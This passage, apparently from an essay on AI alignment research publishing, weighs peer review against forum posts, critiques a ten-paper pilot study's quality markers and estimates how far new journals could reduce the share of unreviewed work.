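An alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience argued that preparing conference papers could halve some people's research output, or worse if it changed what they chose to work on. The researcher, who had published no refereed alignment papers in two years of full-time work, believed that posts and conversations had reached far more neuroscientists than papers would have. A few journal authors had remarked that only their collaborators and referees had read their paper so closely before. Someone who had left neuroscience to write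 on LessWrong thought that public comments did the job of referees much faster.

The neuroscience example is a real success, but probably not typical. The supporter of journals replied that most people in the community seek out other scientists much less actively, and that newcomers without a doctorate need a record that outsiders recognise. The claim about duplicated work is also less certain than it sounds, because it rests on impressions. Sending a random sample of theoretical posts to specialists would show how often such posts duplicate existing work.

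Much of the argument is about time and habit, which a journal can only partly change. The new venues save authors some work by accepting submissions in any format and leaving conversion until after acceptance. Authors must still check their proofs and read the earlier literature, and the academic side thinks most of the benefit comes from that work. Several people in the argument favoured preprints as a compromise, but posting more preprints without then publishing in peer-reviewed venues won't reduce the share of the literature outside them.

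### Whether venue indicates quality

The dispute would be easier to settle with evidence that reviewed alignment papers are better than unreviewed ones. A study by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, might supply some, but so far it has results only for a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone. The preregistered plan is to have two people score each of at least 30 randomly chosen alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers.

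| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie puts most weight on the third row. None of the ten papers cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, and Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. That is a little strong. When a sample contains no cases, the upper end of this kind of interval is

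$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{10+3.84}\approx 28\%$$

so even a perfectly random sample would be compatible with independent verification in a quarter of all papers. The marker is also a hard one to meet in any field, because most replications appear after the paper they test, and the paper can't cite them.

The figure in the first row mostly reflects the mix of subjects in the sample. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness met the marker, and none of the six on human feedback or interpretability did. A sample with two red-teaming papers instead of three would probably have given a lower figure.

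The pilot doesn't compare reviewed papers with unreviewed ones. Navaie divided the sample by subject, and theory isn't one of the four subjects. Even the full study would be small for this comparison. If it had 15 reviewed and 15 unreviewed papers, and four of the reviewed papers but none of the unreviewed ones met a marker, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test). Careful authors may also be more likely to submit their papers for review, which would make reviewed papers look better whatever the referees did.

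These results don't support treating venue as a sign of quality in alignment research. A high share of work outside peer-reviewed venues means that much of the literature has had no formal outside check, but it doesn't measure how much of that work is wrong.

### How far the venues could move the share

A new venue lowers the share of work outside peer-reviewed venues only if it publishes papers that would otherwise have stayed unreviewed. The Alignment Journal, for example, will consider greatly expanded versions of conference papers, but those already count as reviewed. If a corpus has $N$ works and a new venue accepts $k$ that no other venue would have reviewed, the share falls by $k/N$.

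No recent count of theoretical work exists, so suppose researchers produce 250 such works a year, about the yearly average if the 988 works in the foundations cluster were spread over four years. For safety research as a whole, the three conferences account for at least about 1,440 reviewed papers in 2026, including the earlier estimate for NeurIPS. The share therefore can't fall by more than $k/(1{,}440+k)$.

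| Papers accepted in a year that would have stayed unreviewed | Fall in the share for theory | Largest possible fall for all safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 points | 0.6 points |
| 25 | 10 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 40 points | 6.5 points |

The first row matches the nine papers in the first issue of ILIAD's Proceedings, as if they had been archival. For the second, the journal would have to accept as many papers in a year as the Proceedings had submissions when ILIAD described them in 2025. A number between these two rows seems a reasonable guess for the journal's first full year. The last row looks out of reach for now. At $3,000 a paper, 100 acceptances would cost $300,000 in reviewers' fees, or twice that if half the reviewed papers were rejected.

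These figures treat a journal paper as equal to one forum post, which probably understates the effect on theory. Suppose that all 250 works are unreviewed posts, and that 25 journal papers each condense five of them. If each paper and its posts count as a single work, 150 works remain, of which 125 are unreviewed. The unreviewed share then falls from 100% to 83%, rather than to the 90% it would reach if each paper replaced one post.

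Even a small journal would greatly increase the amount of peer-reviewed alignment theory. If it published 25 papers on agent foundations in a year, it would nearly match the three conferences' total since 2019.
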